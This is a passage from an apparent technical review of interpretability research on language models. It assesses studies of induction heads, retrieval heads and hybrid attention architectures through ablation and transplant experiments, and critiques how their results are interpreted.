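If induction heads drove few-shot learning, training a model to have more of them might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the text samples, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions reversed the second copy or mixed the two directions. Every version at a given size had the same number of training steps, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

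At the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks and more heads with a positive score, so the claim that the exercises reliably strengthen induction fits the smaller models better. Scores on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed at any size. On 19 tasks from the function-vector literature, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. The exercises also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text.

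Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, which means one head per layer in layers of 12 to 24 heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks for models trained on natural text alone and for models trained with forward copying.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
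|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the drop was largest in the model trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that such models depend on a few induction heads, while training with copying exercises spreads the same behaviour over more heads that can compensate for one another. The table supports this less well at 0.5 billion parameters, where the gap between removing induction heads and removing random heads is larger for the copying exercises (14.1 points) than for natural text (10.4). Removing random heads also improved one model by 17%, so the measurements are probably noisy.

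The drop of 19.5% at 1 billion parameters seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads had little effect in models above that size. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and they tested on tasks used to find function vectors. Some or all of the drop could come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. This objection does not affect their main finding that training can make induction heads more visible without making the model any better at few-shot tasks or more dependent on those heads.

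### Repeating a list in order

Induction heads have a clearer role in behaviour that more closely matches their definition. Bajaj and colleagues gave models a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They averaged the models' next-word predictions over 5,000 shufflings to remove the effect of meaning. They tested four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma), each before and after instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests.

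Five of the eight models clearly favoured the word that had followed the repeated one in the list. When Bajaj and colleagues ablated the 100 heads with the highest induction scores, this preference shrank or almost disappeared. In instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability of the following word was 0.42% after ablating one head and 0.02% after ablating 100. In Mistral it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Ablating induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than ablating the same number across all layers, so the behaviour depended on heads throughout the model.

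As a control, Bajaj and colleagues removed 100 random heads from outside the top 300 for induction. In seven of the eight models, this strengthened the preference for the following word. They suggest that some other heads normally work against this kind of recall. If so, a search for heads whose removal reduces the behaviour would miss this part of the mechanism.

A second experiment used few-shot prompts in which each example was a list of 14 letters followed by the same list, and the model then had to reproduce a new list. Only Llama and Qwen could do this reliably, and removing induction heads reduced their performance more than removing random heads did. This result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because this task requires the model to repeat a sequence from the prompt, while giving an antonym or a translation requires it to produce a word that may not be in the prompt.

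The induction score was still a poor predictor of differences between models. Llama had higher average scores than Qwen, but in the first experiment Qwen clearly favoured the following word and Llama hardly did. The scores were also close together within most models. In base Mistral they averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the 100 heads that Bajaj and colleagues removed differed from many of the rest only in degree.

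### Five induction heads and the group around them

The studies so far chose heads by their behaviour on some input. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped them by their weights instead. For every component that writes to the residual stream and every later one that reads from it, including MLP neurons, he computed a coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

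$W$ is the matrix through which the first component writes, $R$ is the matrix through which the second reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coefficient is 0 when the second component reads from none of the directions the first writes to, and it rises towards 1 as their strongest directions line up. A previous-token head and an induction head should have a high coupling, because the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head's output. The strongest couplings between heads picked out the known induction circuits, although Wang had not specified what to look for.

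Wang then grouped strongly coupled heads into communities. One community in GPT-2 Small contained all five of the model's known induction heads, two of the three main heads that copy the right name in the John-and-Mary task, and some other heads. Ablating the whole community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from context, but this effect can't be credited to the five induction heads alone. Finding their share would require ablating only those five, and separately ablating the rest of the community while leaving the five intact. If the other members account for much of the loss, the community ablation would overstate the five heads' share, just as earlier ablations overstated the share of induction heads by including function-vector heads.

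Wang also used the couplings of all the heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that induction depends on. Deleting it removed 82–96% of the induction ability of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. This locates induction in a channel between components rather than in a list of heads. Any head or MLP block can read from or write to that channel, so deleting it tests their combined contribution.

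## Retrieval heads in long documents

To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find a few relevant words among tens of thousands and carry them to the position where it writes the answer. Literal induction is rarely enough, because the words just before the answer in the document seldom reappear at the end of the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, attributed this ability to a small group of attention heads they called retrieval heads. They searched only among heads. Researchers who later scored heads in other ways got partly different lists, and removing the heads on some of those lists did more damage than removing the original ones.

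### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question whose answer appears only in the needle. One needle is a sentence about San Francisco, which names eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the city's best activity. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions from memory.

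A head counts as copying a token if two things hold while the model generates that token. The head's largest attention weight must fall inside the needle, and the token there must be the one the model is generating. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle has 10 tokens and the model repeats them all. If the head's largest attention weight is on the right token for seven of them, the head scores 0.7. For each of the other three, it might put 0.30 of its attention on the right token and 0.35 on the first token of the document. Those three add nothing to the score, even though the two weights are close. The score also doesn't measure what the head adds to the residual stream.

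Wu and colleagues used three sets, each with a needle, a question and a haystack. They ran each set at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths, for about 600 tests per model. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score across the tests was above 0.1. Ma and Okazaki (2026) still start from this average and a threshold in *From Interpretability to Performance*.

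A head that copies one of the needle's ten tokens in every test copies the same average share of the needle as a head that copies all of it in one test out of ten and nothing in the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama 2 7B with its context extended to 80,000 tokens, 12 heads did so in every test. In Yi-6B-200K, 36 did.

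### How many heads pass

Wu and colleagues tested models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral). In each model, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed the 0.1 threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The size of the group depends heavily on the threshold. In the conference version, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that only 0.1% to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5, so most retrieval heads copy less than half of the needle on average. The README for their code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024) reproduces, lists the ten strongest heads in the extended Llama 2 7B, with scores from 0.94 down to 0.40.

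Further training changes the scores little. The correlation between the scores of a base model and those of a model derived from it was 0.84 for Llama 2 7B and its long-context version, 0.87 for Qwen1.5 14B and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a larger model that was probably built from it. This is good evidence that the heads form during the original training. Between families the correlation was close to zero, but this is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and two models trained separately could have equivalent heads in different places.

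### Removing the heads

Wu and colleagues then ablated heads by masking their attention, starting with the highest-scoring heads, and tested the models on new needles. In the extended Llama 2 7B, the average needle score was 63.6 out of 100 without the top 20 heads and 94.7 without 20 random heads. Without the top 50, roughly 5% of the heads, every model in the experiment scored below 50.

As more heads were removed, the models shifted from giving incomplete answers, such as mentioning the park but not the sandwich, to making up fluent but wrong ones, such as going to the beach. Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker heads can recover part of the needle when the strongest are missing, which is a form of partial redundancy.

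They also tested Mistral 7B Instruct on questions about recent news articles, where the answer had to come from the text. They report that ablating retrieval heads reduced F1, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 9.2 and 23.1. The values in the conference version suggest that these are gaps to the random-head control:

| Heads ablated | F1 without retrieval heads | F1 without random heads | Gap |
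|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 | 23.1 |

The intact model scored 55.7, so the losses from ablating retrieval heads were 8.2 and 23.4 points. The difference is small and does not change the conclusion.

The effect of ablating retrieval heads on reasoning depended on the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs). When the model wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought), ablating retrieval heads lowered its scores substantially, and it often overlooked information in the question. When it had to answer immediately, ablating either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference.

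### The untested MLP blocks and the random control

Wu and colleagues suggest that immediate answers survived because they came from knowledge stored in the feed-forward (MLP) layers. They cite Geva and colleagues for the view that these layers store knowledge, and Olsson and colleagues for the view that attention layers implement algorithms. But GSM8K problems include their numbers in the question, so stored knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Also, if a model seldom solves such problems in one step, its accuracy can't fall much.

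Wu and colleagues never ablated an MLP block, and their score could not have identified one, because it is defined by attention weights, which MLP blocks don't have. The experiments show that the top heads are jointly necessary for good performance on the needle test, but not that these heads could find the needle without the MLP blocks. The evidence therefore doesn't support the division of labour between attention heads and MLP blocks that Wu and colleagues assumed from the start.

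Neither version of the paper describes drawing the random control heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, and the README mentions only "K random heads". The ten strongest heads in the extended Llama 2 7B are all in layers 6 to 21 of 32, counting from zero. About half the heads in a uniform random draw would be outside that range. Some of the difference between retrieval heads and random heads could therefore come from their layers.

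### Scoring attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argued that copying is too narrow a criterion, since models also paraphrase and reason about what they find. They scored each head by how much attention the question's tokens pay to the passages that contain the evidence:

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

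Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the set of relevant passages, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the head's attention weight from a question token to a passage token. If the four tokens of a question put 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 of their attention on the evidence, the score is the average, 0.2. Unlike the original score, this one counts all attention to the evidence, even when another position gets more, and can be computed without knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues computed it on 70 examples from a benchmark of questions about long chat histories.

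They then ablated the top 32 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 3% of the total, and the model failed the needle test almost completely. Ablating the top 32 heads by Wu and colleagues' score caused a much smaller decline, even though that score was designed around needle tests.

The two top-32 lists had eight heads in common, and the two top-64 lists had 32. Random lists drawn from the model's 1,024 heads would share about one and four heads respectively, so the scores are clearly related. The scores may pick out different stages of the same process. The query-focused score measures attention while the model reads the question, and the original score measures it while the model writes the answer. If the heads active during the answer depend on those active during the question to find the evidence, ablating the question-stage heads would disable both. These ablations are consistent with that explanation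 but don't test it.

### Controls from the same layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, studied models that accept text, images, audio and video. Their needle was a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken aloud or shown for one second in a banner. Like Zhang and colleagues, they measured each head's attention from the question to the evidence. They then subtracted the head's attention to the same place when the question was uninformative. This control, which the original experiments lacked, removes any fixed preference for that position or content.

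For each set of heads they ablated, they also ablated the same number of other heads in each layer, chosen at random, and repeated this with three seeds. With all its heads, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B identified 98.3% of the spoken numbers. It identified none without the top 5% of heads by their score, and 96.9% without the matched random heads. Removing the top 5% also eliminated audio retrieval in the other three models they tested and most of the visual retrieval.

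In these models, then, losing that many heads in those layers doesn't by itself cause the damage. This makes a layer effect a less likely explanation for Wu and colleagues' results too, although they used different models and a different score.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads are specific to finding hidden numbers. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, 14 heads were among the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers. Ablating them lowered scores on all eight of the other benchmarks more than ablating matched random heads did, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The largest extra drop was 22.3 points on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, where the intact model scored 72.5. These heads evidently do more than find hidden numbers, though tasks with images also require the model to use information from its input.

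### Tracing the answer back to the heads

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used an attribution method instead of attention weights. The method works backwards through the model from the answer's logit, giving each component a share called its relevance. Relevance includes a component's indirect contributions as well as its direct one.

Kahardipraja and colleagues compared two conditions. In the open-book condition, the prompt contained a false statement, for example that Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter, and the model answered accordingly. In the closed-book condition, it had no document and answered correctly from memory. The score of head $h$ is the difference between its average relevance $R_h$ in the two conditions:

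$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\left[R_h(\text{false answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\left[R_h(\text{true answer})\right]$$

They called the 100 highest-scoring heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest-scoring heads "parametric heads", because a model's stored knowledge is in its parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, they removed heads from each group in the condition where that group should matter most. Removing 20 heads reduced recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the response, by 14% to 64% depending on the dataset and condition. Removing 100 reduced it by 44% to 69%. Removing 20 in-context heads reduced recall about as much as removing 100 heads ranked by Wu and colleagues' score. Removing random heads had almost no effect.

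The functions of the two groups partly overlapped. Removing parametric heads hardly affected open-book answers, but removing in-context heads also noticeably reduced closed-book performance. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that some in-context heads process the question. They divided the in-context heads into task heads, which respond to the question, and retrieval heads, which respond to the answer in the document.

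To test whether they could induce copying, they also hid titles of famous poems in biographies and increased the attention of 40 retrieval heads to those titles. Llama 3.1 8B then reproduced the titles with a recall of 93%, compared with 16% when they did the same to random heads. With the rest of the model intact, directing these heads to a piece of text was therefore enough to make the model copy it.

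The parametric heads are some evidence against the view that MLP blocks store knowledge and attention only moves it around. Kahardipraja and colleagues took the outputs of these heads for one person and inserted them while the model answered a question about another. The three models they tested then gave the first person's details with a recall of 35% to 44%, compared with 7% to 13% for random heads. But the heads may be passing on facts from earlier MLP blocks. They studied only heads and left the interaction with MLP blocks as an open question.

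### Different heads for different tokens

All of these scores average over many examples and produce one fixed list of heads per model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied Wu and colleagues' copying criterion separately to each generated token. Their needle was a random string of characters, so the model could not have seen it in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads met the criterion per token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once.

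Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between a fixed list of heads and the active heads using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the index was 0.35 with the fixed top 20 and 0.12 with the fixed top 100. They interpret this drop as evidence that a fixed list misses most of the active heads, even when the list is longer.

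Lin and colleagues' numbers support the opposite conclusion. If 13 heads are active and all of them are among the fixed top 100, the index is 13/100, or 0.13, because the other 87 heads on the list still count in the denominator. A value of 0.12 is therefore close to the maximum for 13 active heads. Multiplying the index by the length of the fixed list gives a lower bound on the average number of active heads that are on the list, assuming that they averaged both figures over the same tokens.

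| Model | Heads active per token | Of these, in the fixed top 20 | Of these, in the fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | at least 7.0 | at least 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | at least 6.3 | at least 9.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | at least 9.2 | at least 18.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | at least 4.2 | at least 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | at least 3.7 | at least 6.1 |

The retrieval heads active on each token vary, mostly within a stable group of about 100. A fixed list of 20 can therefore miss a substantial share of the heads active on a given token, but a fixed list of 100 includes nearly all of them.

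For the ablations, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for every token, first to identify the active heads and then to generate the token again with those heads masked. This nearly eliminated correct answers in Llama 3.1 8B. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list, or at random, reduced accuracy far less. In a separate test with a 5,000-token haystack, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20 active heads. During the masking, other heads began to copy, including about five to seven of the fixed top 20, but this was not enough to preserve the answer.

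The comparison favours the token-by-token method because it selects heads that are attending to the token the model is about to produce, and a fixed list can't use that information. The accuracy measure also counted any answer with even one wrong character as a complete failure.

### Scoring what a head writes

A head can attend strongly to the relevant text without adding anything useful to the answer. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) scored each head by how much its output contributes to the answer's logit. In their illustration, a document mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in Paris. The model has to connect the tower with Paris to answer "Yuki". One head gives 0.30 of its attention to "Eiffel Tower", but its output does not favour "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 but raises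 the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3. A score based on attention would rank the first head higher.

For the answer token $y$ and each position $j$ in the text, they calculated

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write from that position at full attention, and $u_y$ is the row of the model's final matrix that gives the logit of $y$. The score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle minus the sum over the rest of the text, scaled down to the needle's length. For a needle of 20 tokens in a text of 2,000, a head might contribute 1.3 logits from the needle and 9.9 from the other 1,980 tokens. The second figure scales to $9.9 \times 20/1980 = 0.1$, so the score is 1.2.

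Gema and colleagues tested six models on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share few words with the needle. They ablated heads by replacing each one's query, which helps determine where the head attends, with an average query that did not vary with the input. They measured answers with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.401 with no heads ablated.

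| How they ranked the heads | ROUGE-L with the top 50 ablated |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the answer's logit | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from standard needle tests | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were ablated. The attention-only method in the second row is a useful control because it makes the same comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but leaves out what the head writes. It achieved about half of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' score. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B, but the attention-only method did more damage in Gemma 3 27B, leaving a score of 0.118 against 0.369 with 20 heads ablated. Measuring what heads write made the results more consistent across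 models but did not always improve them.

One objection is that removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower that logit, whether or not the heads retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues responded by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level. However, a head also gets a negative score if what it reads in the needle lowers the answer's logit, and removing such a head should not hurt performance. The control is therefore convincing only to the extent that the removed heads supported the answer.

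The specificity tests are stronger. With the selected heads ablated, the models could still answer factual questions from memory and do simple arithmetic. On standard needle tests, where the answer is a literal copy, performance fell in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. On two further long-document benchmarks, removing these heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy on MuSiQue dropped from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma models and OLMo, removing Wu and colleagues' heads did more damage on MuSiQue, so the best list of heads depends on the model and the task.

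Gema and colleagues also used activation patching to measure the effect of individual heads. The top 10 heads by patching and the top 10 by their score had only two heads in common in Qwen3 8B, and three in Gemma 3 12B. They therefore treat their list as a group of heads that matter collectively, not as a ranking of individual heads.

The score measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer, which favours heads in later layers. A head that reads from the position of "Eiffel Tower" can write "Yuki" only if an earlier head has already moved information about Yuki there, since the reading head's fixed weights don't link the tower to the character. MLP blocks may also have helped to connect the tower with Paris. The score would leave out the contributions of both the earlier head and the MLP blocks.

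## Retrieval from context when the other layers are tested too

Hybrid language models have a few ordinary attention layers among many layers of another kind that needs less computation, and both kinds move information between positions. A researcher can switch off one kind, leave the other running, and check whether the model still finds an answer in its prompt. Switching off all the attention in an ordinary transformer reveals little, since no other component moves information between positions.

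### Two ways to carry information forward

Another name for ordinary attention is softmax attention, after the function that turns its scores into weights. It stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so each new token costs more as the text grows. A linear-attention layer instead compresses the earlier text into a state $S$, a grid of numbers whose size never changes. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, give the update and the readout for one type:

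$$S_t = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

At each token the layer fades the old state by $\lambda_t$, adds the product of the new key and value, and reads the result with the query. If $\lambda$ is a single constant below 1, the output works out to

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \lambda^{t-s}\,(k_s \cdot q_t)\, v_s$$

Every earlier value contributes according to how well its key matches the query, and older values count for less. There is no softmax to sharpen the differences, so values with similar keys blur together. This helps explain why models made only of linear-attention layers struggle to repeat something exactly, such as a phone number from several paragraphs back. State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, also keep a fixed-size state, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) counts them as linear attention too.

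### Switching off all the softmax attention

In *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen, Michalak tested three hybrids: RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The models had to repeat the sentence about Dolores Park from prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. With all softmax attention set to zero, the two RecurrentGemma models scored 0% and Jamba about 3%. Repeating the document and the question in the prompt, a technique that helps pure state-space models, made almost no difference.

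Michalak concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on softmax attention and that the state-space layers do not contribute to it. In a workshop paper on the same experiments, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) call this "complete functional segregation".

The ablations support a narrower conclusion, that the other layers can't do this task without softmax attention. Michalak never removed a state-space layer or an MLP block. If retrieval needs both softmax attention and the state-space layers, removing either would destroy it, as in the earlier example where two heads must both work.

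Another of Michalak's experiments suggests that the other layers contribute to retrieval. He switched off softmax attention in RecurrentGemma-2B only while the model read the prompt, and switched it back on for the answer. Accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 50.3% for the intact model. The prompt's keys and values, which softmax attention used during the answer, had therefore been computed using only the token vectors, the state-space layers and the MLP blocks, although the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

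Removing softmax attention also lowered scores on tests other than the needle test. Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, which left it near chance. It lost 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of simpler language tests. Keeping 5 of the 32 heads in each softmax layer limited the MMLU loss to about six points. Michalak and Abreu describe retrieval in that version as near-perfect and say that the model kept 84% of its MMLU performance. But the thesis gives relative losses of 7.4% on MMLU and 16.4% on the needle test, so the 84% is probably the needle result.

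### Cutting a model off after a given layer

The drop on MMLU may itself be a retrieval failure. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, point out that a model taking this test has to find the letter printed next to the right answer. To locate this step, they removed layers of Llama 3.1 8B from the top down and fed the output of the last remaining layer directly into the final scoring step. Scores on six benchmarks of factual and commonsense knowledge fell steadily. The MMLU score stayed stable until they removed one particular layer, then dropped sharply.

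They kept the smallest version that still did well, then removed its layers one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. Layers 16 and 17 were both critical, and most of each layer's contribution came from one head. The head in layer 16, which they call a gather head, collects information about each answer option at the line break that ends it. The head in layer 17, an aggregate head, attends from the end of the prompt to those line breaks, and most strongly to the one that ends the correct option. With only these two heads left in the two layers, accuracy was 66.3%. Without either one, it was about 25%, the same as guessing.

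The full model depended on these two heads much less than the cut-down model did. When looking up values in a 20-entry dictionary, it scored 85.6% intact, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. One likely reason is that the cut-down model had lost components that could compensate, including every layer above 17. Truncation can therefore make a head look more necessary than it is. Bick and colleagues also warn that their method works less well when the cooperating heads are in layers far from each other.

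They then disabled nine softmax heads in the hybrid model Zamba2-7B. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its knowledge scores stayed stable. They concluded that softmax attention performs the aggregation in hybrids. Their test is more specific than Michalak's, but it also left every state-space layer unchanged.

### Removing and transplanting linear attention

Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds of layer. They gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel", and asked for the value of one key. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers, arranged as eight blocks of three linear-attention layers with a softmax layer after each block. They truncated it in the same way as Bick and colleagues and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the full model scores 1:

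$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/8}{\text{full-model accuracy} - 1/8}$$

Retrieval scores stayed at chance until the truncated model included layer 19, a softmax layer, and then jumped to 0.67. Knowledge scores rose gradually. With its first 24 of 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its full retrieval performance and 47% of its full knowledge performance. This seems to support Michalak's view, but truncation leaves every layer below the cut in place, and layer 19 may depend on any of them.

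Zeng and colleagues therefore removed the linear attention from one block at a time by setting its output to zero, leaving the MLPs and all the softmax layers intact. Removing it from the first block reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, and removing it from only the first layer reduced accuracy to 0.05. So softmax attention is not sufficient for retrieval in this model.

However, this removal damages much more than retrieval. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 10.6 to 1,059. When they replaced the whole first block with a linear map applied to each token separately, retrieval accuracy returned to 1.00 and perplexity fell to 44.7. The later layers need the first block to convert the tokens into a usable form, but for this task the block doesn't need to move information between positions. The removal is evidence against the claim that the other layers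 contribute nothing, but it isn't evidence that linear attention helps determine what the model retrieves.

Zeng and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that shared a dictionary but asked about different words, such as "banana" in the first and "ginger" in the second. They copied one block's linear-attention output at the last position from the first run into the second. When they copied the output of layers 16 to 18, just below softmax layer 19, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of pairs. Transplants from other blocks never had this effect. They call layers 16 to 18 the address block.

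The address block mainly affects the query in layer 19. Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly layer 19 favoured the right dictionary entry, as a difference in log attention. Computing the query without the address block reduced the difference from 5.45 to 1.36, while computing the keys without the block reduced it only to 4.80. Copying the block's recurrent state from just before the last token also redirected 99% of answers. Linear attention therefore carries information about which key the question is about, and softmax attention uses that information to look up the value.

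Removing the address block nevertheless left accuracy at 1.00, because softmax layers 23 and 27 still recovered the answer. The removal did reduce the logit difference from 23.8 to 11.6, and layer 19's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. Measuring only accuracy after removal would therefore have missed the block's role. Testing one layer at a time would also have missed it, because transplanting any one of the block's three layers redirected no answers and removing any one left accuracy at 0.99 or higher.

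The table shows the results for six Qwen3.5 models. The figures appear to be averages over three prompt formats, which would explain why the 9B model scores 0.92 here. In the two largest models, no single block redirects the answer, so their figures are for several address blocks together.

| Model | Accuracy without the address blocks | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
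| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

How necessary the blocks are varies greatly between these models, but transplanting the blocks' output redirects most answers in all of them. A transplant shows that this output can determine which entry the model retrieves, but it does not rule out other ways for the model to form the query.

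Zeng and colleagues also replaced the address block of Granite4.0-1B, a hybrid from IBM, with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.01 when they removed the block without replacing it. Accuracy fell to 0.28 when they switched off the linear attention in the transplanted block, and to 0.24 when they used a per-token linear map instead. So the address block, unlike the first block, has to move information between positions.

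### Comparing the two groups of hybrids

Michalak's data are compatible with the results of Zeng and colleagues. Retrieval fails without softmax attention in one group of models, and without the first linear attention layers in the other.

The models differ too much for either study to settle the question for the other's models. RecurrentGemma and Jamba differ from Qwen3.5 in their linear-attention mechanisms and proportions of softmax layers, and RecurrentGemma's softmax attention covers only the latest 2,048 tokens when generating text. The tasks also differ, since a dictionary of eight pairs is far shorter than most of Michalak's prompts. To find out whether Jamba's state-space layers form the query, someone would have to remove and transplant them in Jamba. It is plausible that they do, because Qwen3.5 and Granite gave similar results despite using different kinds of linear attention.

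Zhou and colleagues still describe softmax layers as the "sole locus of long-range recall" in hybrids. They found that training on worked mathematical reasoning reduced HypeNet-9B's score on one needle test from 67.2% to 9.4% at 256,000 tokens. Restoring only the softmax layers' old query and key matrices recovered some of the lost ability, for example raising HypeNet-5B's score on a harder version of the test from 65.4% to 76.4%. This is good evidence that those matrices matter for retrieval. But a query matrix acts on a vector that lower layers have produced, so the result is equally compatible with linear attention supplying information that the query depends on.

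### Which layers copy a name

Researchers can also isolate layers in an ordinary transformer by controlling which layers' attention can read a particular word. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, using 100 names and five prompt templates. One template states that Einstein is the speaker's friend and then asks for the friend's name.

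Their first method, "genie-in-a-bottle", lets the last position read the name only within a chosen window of layers. They ran the prompt up to the start of the window and saved the vector at the name's position. They placed that vector in a second run, continued to the end of the window, and saved the vector at the last position. Finally, they placed the last-position vector in a run where another word had replaced the name, and let the model finish.

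Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers never produced the name in the first half of the model but did in the second half, where success peaked around layer 20 and again near the end. For the 8- and 10-layer windows, success dipped between these peaks, around layer 24. The best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery.

In the reverse test, "attention lobotomy", they set the attention weights on the name to zero in eight layers at a time and left all other weights unchanged. Removing this attention in the first half of the layers caused few or no failures. Removing it in the second half caused many, especially in roughly the same two groups of layers.

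He and colleagues call the two groups both necessary and sufficient. Strictly, that can't be true of each group separately, because if one group can produce a name without the other, the other isn't necessary for that name. The results show that each group can supply some answers and that losing either causes some failures. The sufficiency test also used only one-token names and left out prompts on which the model already failed when the other words could not attend to the name.

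In one version of the window test, He and colleagues let layers outside the window attend to the name's position, where those layers received the unrelated replacement word. They expected this competing word to reduce success, but success generally rose, especially for late windows. They conclude that early layers contribute indirectly, because their attention to that position prepares later layers to read it. Alternatively, blocking the attention may have put the model into an unusual state, and allowing it again may have made the later layers' input more normal.

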